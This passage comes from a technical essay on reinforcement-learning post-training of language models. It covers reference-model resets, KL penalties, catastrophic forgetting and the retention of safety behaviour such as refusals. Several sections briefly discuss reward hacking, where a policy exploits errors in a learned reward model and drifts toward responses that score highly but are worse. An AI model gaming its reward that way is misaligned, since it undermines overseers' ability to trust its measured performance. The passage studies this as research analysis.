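Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models reset the reference without using an explicit penalty. Their objective comes from taking the logarithm of the target formula:

(1/η) log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = r(y) − b,

where b is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides on responses from π_t. Since π_t is in the denominator, the loss itself limits how far the policy moves, and it needs no importance ratios.

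Nobody knows b exactly, so Kimi K2 uses the average reward instead. In the earlier example of three responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average reward is 0.5, but the correct b at η = 1 is 0.77. With 0.5, the equation gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.45, which add up to 1.31. No policy can match them, and the best fit is closer to π_t than the intended target is.

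A stronger penalty reduces the error. At η = 0.1, the correct b is 0.52, very close to the average. Huang and colleagues used this to prove that the Kimi objective also preserves coverage, though it needs more rounds because each one moves the policy less. Estimating b from additional samples, which K1.5 considered, lets each round move the policy further but requires more responses. The proof explains why the design is reasonable, but it doesn't show that resets account for the Kimi models' performance.

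### Resets in training runs

Developers were resetting models before this theory existed. Elastic Reset, from 2023, periodically replaced the policy with a moving average of its recent weights, then reset the average to the starting model. This pulled the policy back. *Learn Your Reference Model* later introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO that moves the reference forward instead.

In 2025, ProRL applied reference resets to long runs with verifiable rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL found that training stalled after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference came to dominate the objective. It replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored state at the same time.

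*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a run that used the same technique to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The clearest example came at the end of the first stage, when scores had begun to fall. They rose again after a reset, with the training settings unchanged.

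The reset also cleared the optimiser, which weakens that recovery as evidence for moving the reference. The penalty was very small, with a β of 0.0001. In the survey's formula, the penalty contributes β(u − 1) to a token's gradient, where u is again the reference's probability divided by the policy's. With this β, the contribution matches an advantage of 1 only when the reference gives the token about 10,000 times the probability that the policy does. Clearing the optimiser may well have contributed more to the recovery than moving the reference did. Later stages also changed the data, the reward and the number of samples, so the overall gains don't show whether moving the reference helped.

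NVIDIA's team argues that other groups found the penalty for moving away from the reference unhelpful because they mostly began from base models, which have to change a great deal to reason at length. NVIDIA's model could already write coherent reasoning, so keeping it near its starting point did less harm.

The most controlled comparison uses a learned reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often their summaries scored higher than the reference summaries under a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward.

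| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Resets greatly improved GRPO on three of the four models. In a separate test on the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β performed as well as the version with resets. This is good evidence that resets do more than weaken the penalty, as the theory predicts.

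The researchers, however, argue that long training between resets leads the policy to flat regions of the reward, where a small change in the weights hardly affects the score and the reward model is more accurate. They saw the reward model's error fall late in each round, which supports their account, but they did not measure coverage. On a second task, following general instructions, resets helped the smallest of three models slightly but did worse than a fixed penalty on the other two, with 49.2% against 52.8% on the largest. The advantage of resets therefore depends on the task, and they also need many more gradient steps.

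*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when resets and the KL penalty were removed together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

### A penalty that stopped improvement

Moving the reference to a good checkpoint is not enough by itself. Huang, Wu and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the 2024 AIME began to fall, although its training reward was still rising. They then went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference and resumed training with several penalty strengths.

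Without a penalty, the AIME score soon fell again. A β of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. A β of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped the score from improving. Using the original base model as the reference was even worse, and performance deteriorated quickly.

The experiment moved the reference only once, so it is weak evidence against resets. In APMD's theory, progress also stops under a strong penalty if the reference stays fixed. The theory does not explain why the policy gained so little before it stopped improving. With a reward of 0 or 1, a β of 1 allows the odds of a correct answer to rise 2.7-fold in one round, which would raise a success rate from 37% to 61%. Either training fell far short of that target, or the gains on the training problems did not carry over to new ones.

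Huang, Wu and colleagues blame the direction of the KL, which does little to stop the policy from dropping good solutions that the reference would give. As they raised β, the KL of the policy from the reference fell sharply, while the KL in the opposite direction fell much more slowly. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their main runs put the k3 estimator in the loss, whose gradient is that of the opposite KL, as explained earlier. They got similar results with k2, which fits their explanation better.

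ARMOR adds one correct response from the reference model to each group of samples, so the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise lose. It also calculates importance ratios for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which lets the policy move faster towards tokens that are more likely under the reference. For example, if the mixture is 90% policy, the clipping range is 0.2, and a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.1 under the reference, the token's probability can rise to 0.0142 before clipping takes effect, compared with 0.012 without the mixture.

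ARMOR raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6 to 45.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6 to 54.3 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The added responses were enough to keep training stable, but the mixture alone was not. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher scores than never resetting it. These results are evidence against relying on a KL penalty, but in favour of resetting the reference periodically.

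### Correcting responses with the reference model

Ma, Pu and colleagues use the reference model as an editor instead. It reads the prompt and the policy's response, then corrects the response with as few changes as possible. Supervised training teaches the policy to produce the corrected version, but only when that version earns a higher reward than the original. The reference model leaves good responses unchanged, so the constraint has little effect unless a response is flawed.

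In the Llama experiments, this online refiner let the reward keep rising while the KL from the starting model also rose steadily. The team then added the refiner to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, which showed an average relative improvement of 30.8% over DAPO alone on four programming benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from learning from better answers, which neither DAPO nor a KL penalty supplies.

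The rule for accepting corrections prevents the refiner from correcting for flaws in the reward. If the policy finds a bad response that a learned reward model scores highly, a corrected version will probably score lower, and the software will discard it. The refiner can still repair incoherent text that already scores poorly. But it becomes less useful as training goes on, because a fixed editor can improve fewer of the policy's responses once the policy surpasses the editor.

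### The loss of a fixed bound on drift

Resetting the reference has a similar weakness, because each round limits drift from the latest reference but nothing limits the total drift. Training for T rounds with penalty β is equivalent to using a fixed reference with penalty β/T, which becomes negligible as T grows.

In the earlier example with a wrong reward, when β = 1, the first round raises the true reward, but the second lowers it below its starting level, and after four rounds it is close to zero. The coverage guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it protects the responses with the highest measured reward, and here that is the response that exploits the error.

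Resets don't have to end this way, since the true reward was higher with them in the summarisation results. But a developer who uses a learned reward should track the KL from the original supervised model and be ready to stop. DeepSeek took a more thorough approach in its earlier DeepSeekMath work, where it reset the reference when it retrained the reward model, so the new reference came with a reward model trained on more recent responses. With a reliable checker, unlimited drift is less of a concern, at least for the reward itself.

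### A large-scale test of resets

The summarisation and ARMOR experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models were trained with resets at a much larger scale, but as part of complete recipes that don't isolate the effect of the resets. A useful test would train one large supervised model for several thousand steps with no penalty, with fixed penalties of several strengths, and with a strong penalty and regular resets. Every run would clear the optimiser state at the same intervals, so that clearing it could not explain any difference between the runs.

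A further run should keep the original reference and lower its penalty to β/2, then β/3 and so on, each time the other run resets its reference. In theory, both runs then have the same target at every stage. If they performed equally well, the benefit of resets would come from a weaker penalty. If the run with resets did better, the benefit would come from the shorter stages.

Researchers should also sample each checkpoint hundreds of times on problems that the starting model rarely solves. Coverage collapse would show up as a falling chance of finding the best solutions while the average reward rises. The test should include tasks with partial credit, such as writing programs that must be fast as well as correct, because a decent but inferior response cannot displace a better one when answers are only right or wrong.

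## Whether staying close preserves earlier abilities and safety training

Training can improve a model on one task while making it worse at others that the reward does not measure, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In experiments so far, reinforcement learning has usually caused little forgetting, even without a reference penalty. Such a penalty could protect old abilities by limiting how much the model changes, but when measured only on the training prompts, it has failed to prevent some losses elsewhere.

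### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on older public benchmarks and found that PPO had lowered several scores, although its objective included the reference penalty. These results are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
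| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO began from a slightly different supervised model, so the second column is only an approximate starting point. The last column shows the remedy, which adds a term to the PPO objective:

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text.

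The same γ of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes, and labellers liked the resulting responses about as much as before. But the repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8 and the repaired model 15.2, so most of the loss probably occurred before reinforcement learning began.

The team also tried a stronger reference penalty on the smallest model, with GPT-3 as the reference. Even with β at 2, 100 times the default, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

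A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which came from OpenAI's customers and cover far less than the pretraining text. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence measured on an earlier task's own texts limits the loss on that task. For example, if answers to the earlier task have 500 tokens and the KL is 0.0001 nats per token, the total is 0.05 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality accuracy can fall by at most 16 percentage points. The same KL measured on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks have similar prompts.

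### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, nevertheless found that the KL on the new task predicted forgetting well. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some models learned through GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no reference penalty, and others through supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. For mathematics, the supervised models imitated correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The team varied the settings across dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

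GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task only by degrading earlier abilities, most of all in mathematics. Larger supervised models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

A model's benchmark score can drop simply because it has picked up the answer format of its new task, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the original model, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and a supervised model with similar accuracy scored 0.56.

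To find what predicts forgetting, they needed far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so they built a toy task. A small network first learned to label pictures of digits and clothing. It then trained only on the digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Across about 500 saved models per method, a quadratic curve in the KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, a quadratic curve explained 71%.

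This divergence is KL(base ‖ trained), while the usual reference penalty uses KL(trained ‖ base). In the toy task, the penalty's direction did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Total variation distance reached 0.80, and measures of change in the weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to run something close to a causal test. They chose correct labels that kept the network as near as possible to its starting point, then trained it on them by ordinary imitation. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In that setting, imitation was harmful only when its labels moved the network far from its starting point.

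### Why a model's own samples keep it close

GRPO differs from supervised training in two main ways. It learns from the model's own responses, and it learns from wrong responses as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Model's own samples | Samples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Supervised fine-tuning |
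| Correct and wrong responses | GRPO | SimPO |

Both methods in the first column retained earlier abilities better and had lower KL divergence from the starting model at the same accuracy. Learning from wrong responses made little difference.

Their explanation starts from the observation that a task often has many correct responses. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling leaves A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. This policy's KL from the base model is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the lowest of any policy that is always right. If a supervised dataset contains only B, a model that imitates it perfectly is also always right, but its KL is 2.30 nats.

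Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, policy gradient training converges to the nearest policy that is always right. Each round must fit its rescaled target almost exactly, and the set of possible policies must have a geometry that neural networks generally lack.

An ordinary gradient step does not preserve the ratio between A and B. If each answer has its own adjustable score, as in the earlier example of coverage collapse, one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the ratio from 3 to 3.4. But this error favours A, which was already more likely. Even if A eventually took all the probability, the KL would be 1.20 nats, well below the 2.30 nats if B did. The theorem therefore helps explain a tendency more than it provides a guarantee.

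### On-policy data without a clear link to KL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that on-policy data reduces forgetting but doubt that KL explains it. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. The supervised models imitated correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

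| Model and target task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a reference penalty with β = 0.05. Setting β to 0 gave a similar trade-off for every model and task except the Llama models on IFEval. Each run took only one gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect, and the runs without the penalty had no active limit. This is strong evidence that neither limit is needed to retain abilities in short runs on these tasks. The exception suggests that a penalty can still help where reinforcement learning causes some forgetting, since the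 8-billion-parameter Llama lost most on IFEval even with the penalty.

Across two smaller models, three training methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The correlation is weak partly because it pools the tasks. Supervised training on Countdown produced KLs of about 800 to 1,250 nats, compared with 3 to 61 on the other two tasks, but did not cause proportionally more forgetting. Calculating the correlation separately for each task from the same figures gives 0.75 for IFEval, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.90 for Countdown, although each rests on only six models.

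KL was much worse at ranking the supervised models by how much they had forgotten. Chen and colleagues also trained models on correct responses that the starting model itself had written (Self-SFT). In four of six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the model with the larger KL had forgotten less. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign when comparing runs on the same task, but no single threshold is safe for all tasks.

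Self-SFT also raises a problem for the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Self-SFT data is sampled from the nearest policy that is always right, so training on it should keep the model close. Yet training the smallest Llama model this way on MMLU led to a KL of 39 nats and a 34.6-point drop on other tasks. The data contained at most five responses per prompt, and the model may have overfit to their exact wording.

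Supervised training reached the usual target accuracy with little or no forgetting when the team had the model write new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit of fresh responses without sampling before every update.

### The two-mode example

The usual reasoning about KL divergence would predict the opposite result. Imitation minimises the KL of the target from the policy, which heavily penalises the policy for missing anything the target does. Reinforcement learning with a reference penalty minimises the KL in the other direction, which lets the policy concentrate on one kind of good response and abandon the rest.

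To reconcile this with their results, Chen and colleagues represent responses as positions on a line. The ideal policy has two modes, or peaks. The one at −3 represents old knowledge and has 75% of the probability, and the one at 3.5 represents the new task and has the other 25%. The starting policy has the old-knowledge mode in nearly the right place, but its new-task mode is centred at 0.5 instead of 3.5.

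The imitation examples all come from the target hump at 3.5. Imitation first stretches the policy's new hump towards these examples, then moves probability from the old hump to cover them. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy itself. Samples from the old hump already fit the ideal policy, so that hump hardly changes, while samples from the new hump gradually shift the new hump to the right. By the time the policy had learned the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.12 under imitation and hardly at all under reinforcement learning.

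When the policy had only one hump, the order reversed, and reinforcement learning forgot more than imitation. The overlap fell by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under imitation, because a single hump has to leave the old position to reach the new one. With two humps, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was further away.

The example shows how on-policy training can protect old knowledge, but the comparison was not quite equal because imitation used a learning rate 15 times as high. At the lower rate, imitation failed to teach the model the new task.

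Learning rates may matter just as much in language models. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. When the student minimised KL in the same direction as imitation does, lowering the learning rate prevented most forgetting without reducing accuracy on the target task. At equal learning rates, training on the student's own samples caused more forgetting than off-policy training in nearly every comparison. This shows that on-policy data alone is not enough to prevent forgetting, though it does not refute the results for reinforcement learning, because distillation has no reward.

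### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers usually do safety training before adapting a model to a new task, so the model can forget it during adaptation. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the five non-target tasks in each average. The small drops in these averages after GRPO are encouraging, but gains in mathematics can offset a loss of safety in an average.

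In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. Their models had 7 or 32 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics or code. They tested safety directly, using five sets of 40 to 1,000 harmful or provocative prompts and two automatic judges.

The 32-billion-parameter comparison is the most informative because the supervised and reinforcement-learning models all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. However, the supervised models were reasoning models trained by other groups, while Cho and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning models on grade-school mathematics and stopped early. Differences in data and training length could explain some of the gap.

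They also derive a formula for how much safety changes at the optimum of the penalised objective. For a given prompt, the change is at most

|covariance of safety and exp(success/β)| / average of exp(success/β),

with both taken under the reference model. Suppose the reference chooses equally between a careful approach that is always safe and succeeds 40% of the time, and a reckless one that is safe half the time and succeeds 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimum chooses the reckless approach 88% of the time, and the safety rate falls from 75% to 56%. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

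Independence is plausible when the reward only checks arithmetic. But the theorem treats each prompt separately, so it assumes that training on mathematics cannot affect the response to a request for a weapon. In a real network, the same weights produce both responses, and the penalty is normally computed only on the mathematics prompts.

In the broadest test, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to mathematics and to programming, then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction. The average absolute change was 4.96 percentage points after supervised training and 1.53 after GRPO. Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 18 shifted clearly after supervised training and 3 after GRPO.

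All three GRPO shifts occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more facts. Supervised training also changed behaviour for the better about as often as for the worse, so "drift" here does not always mean harm.

Elcock and colleagues then added a reference penalty to supervised training of two of the models.

| Penalty strength β | Average absolute change | Clear shifts, out of 112 measures |
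|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty clearly reduced drift, but it also removed some improvements. Even the strongest penalty left more drift than GRPO had across all four models with a β of only 0.005, which again suggests that GRPO's penalty was not its main protection against drift. However, GRPO's learning rate was a quarter to half that of supervised training, and each combination of model, method and task was run only once.

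All these tests used rewards from checkers on ordinary mathematics and programming tasks. They do not show that safety behaviour would survive training in which the model learns to exploit its reward.

### Rare behaviour that an average can hide

A model can lose behaviour it rarely needs even when its average KL from the starting model is low. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous request. The starting model refuses 99% of these requests, and the trained model refuses 1% but is otherwise unchanged. Counting only the choice of whether to refuse, the KL on the dangerous requests is 4.5 nats, but the average over all conversations is 0.0045. If the training prompts contain only mathematics, the KL measured on them is zero.

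Smaller changes can matter too. If the refusal rate on dangerous requests falls from 99.9% to 99%, the model complies with ten times as many of them, yet the KL on those requests alone is only 0.014 nats.

Benchmarks can also miss such changes. Elcock and colleagues count a behaviour as unchanged if they can show that it shifted by less than 5 percentage points. That is reasonable for a broad survey, but a model whose refusal rate fell from 99% to 97% could count as unchanged while complying with three times as many harmful requests. They also average each result over mathematics and programming, so opposite changes can cancel. Developers should therefore test critical behaviour directly, with enough prompts to detect a small rise in failures. If a model fails none of 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%.

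### Small KL as a cause or a symptom

On-policy training might preserve abilities because it keeps the KL divergence small. Or it might preserve them for another reason, such as gentler updates to shared weights, and produce a small KL as a side effect. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the data source and the KL independently.

| | Small KL on the new task | Large KL on the new task |
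|---|---|---|
| Model's own samples | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a bonus for an unusual but harmless style |
| Fixed samples | Correct responses typical of the starting model | Correct responses in the same unusual style |

Every run would stop at the same accuracy on the new task, and scoring on old tasks would ignore style. Each version would need several learning rates, since a low rate might reduce both KL and forgetting. If a large KL causes forgetting, both large-KL versions should forget more. If on-policy training protects the model in some other way, the on-policy versions should retain their abilities even when the KL is large.

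Another version would penalise KL only on prompts from the old tasks. If this prevented forgetting while KL on the new task stayed large, then new-task KL would accompany forgetting without causing it, and developers would do better to penalise changes in the abilities and safety behaviour they want to keep.
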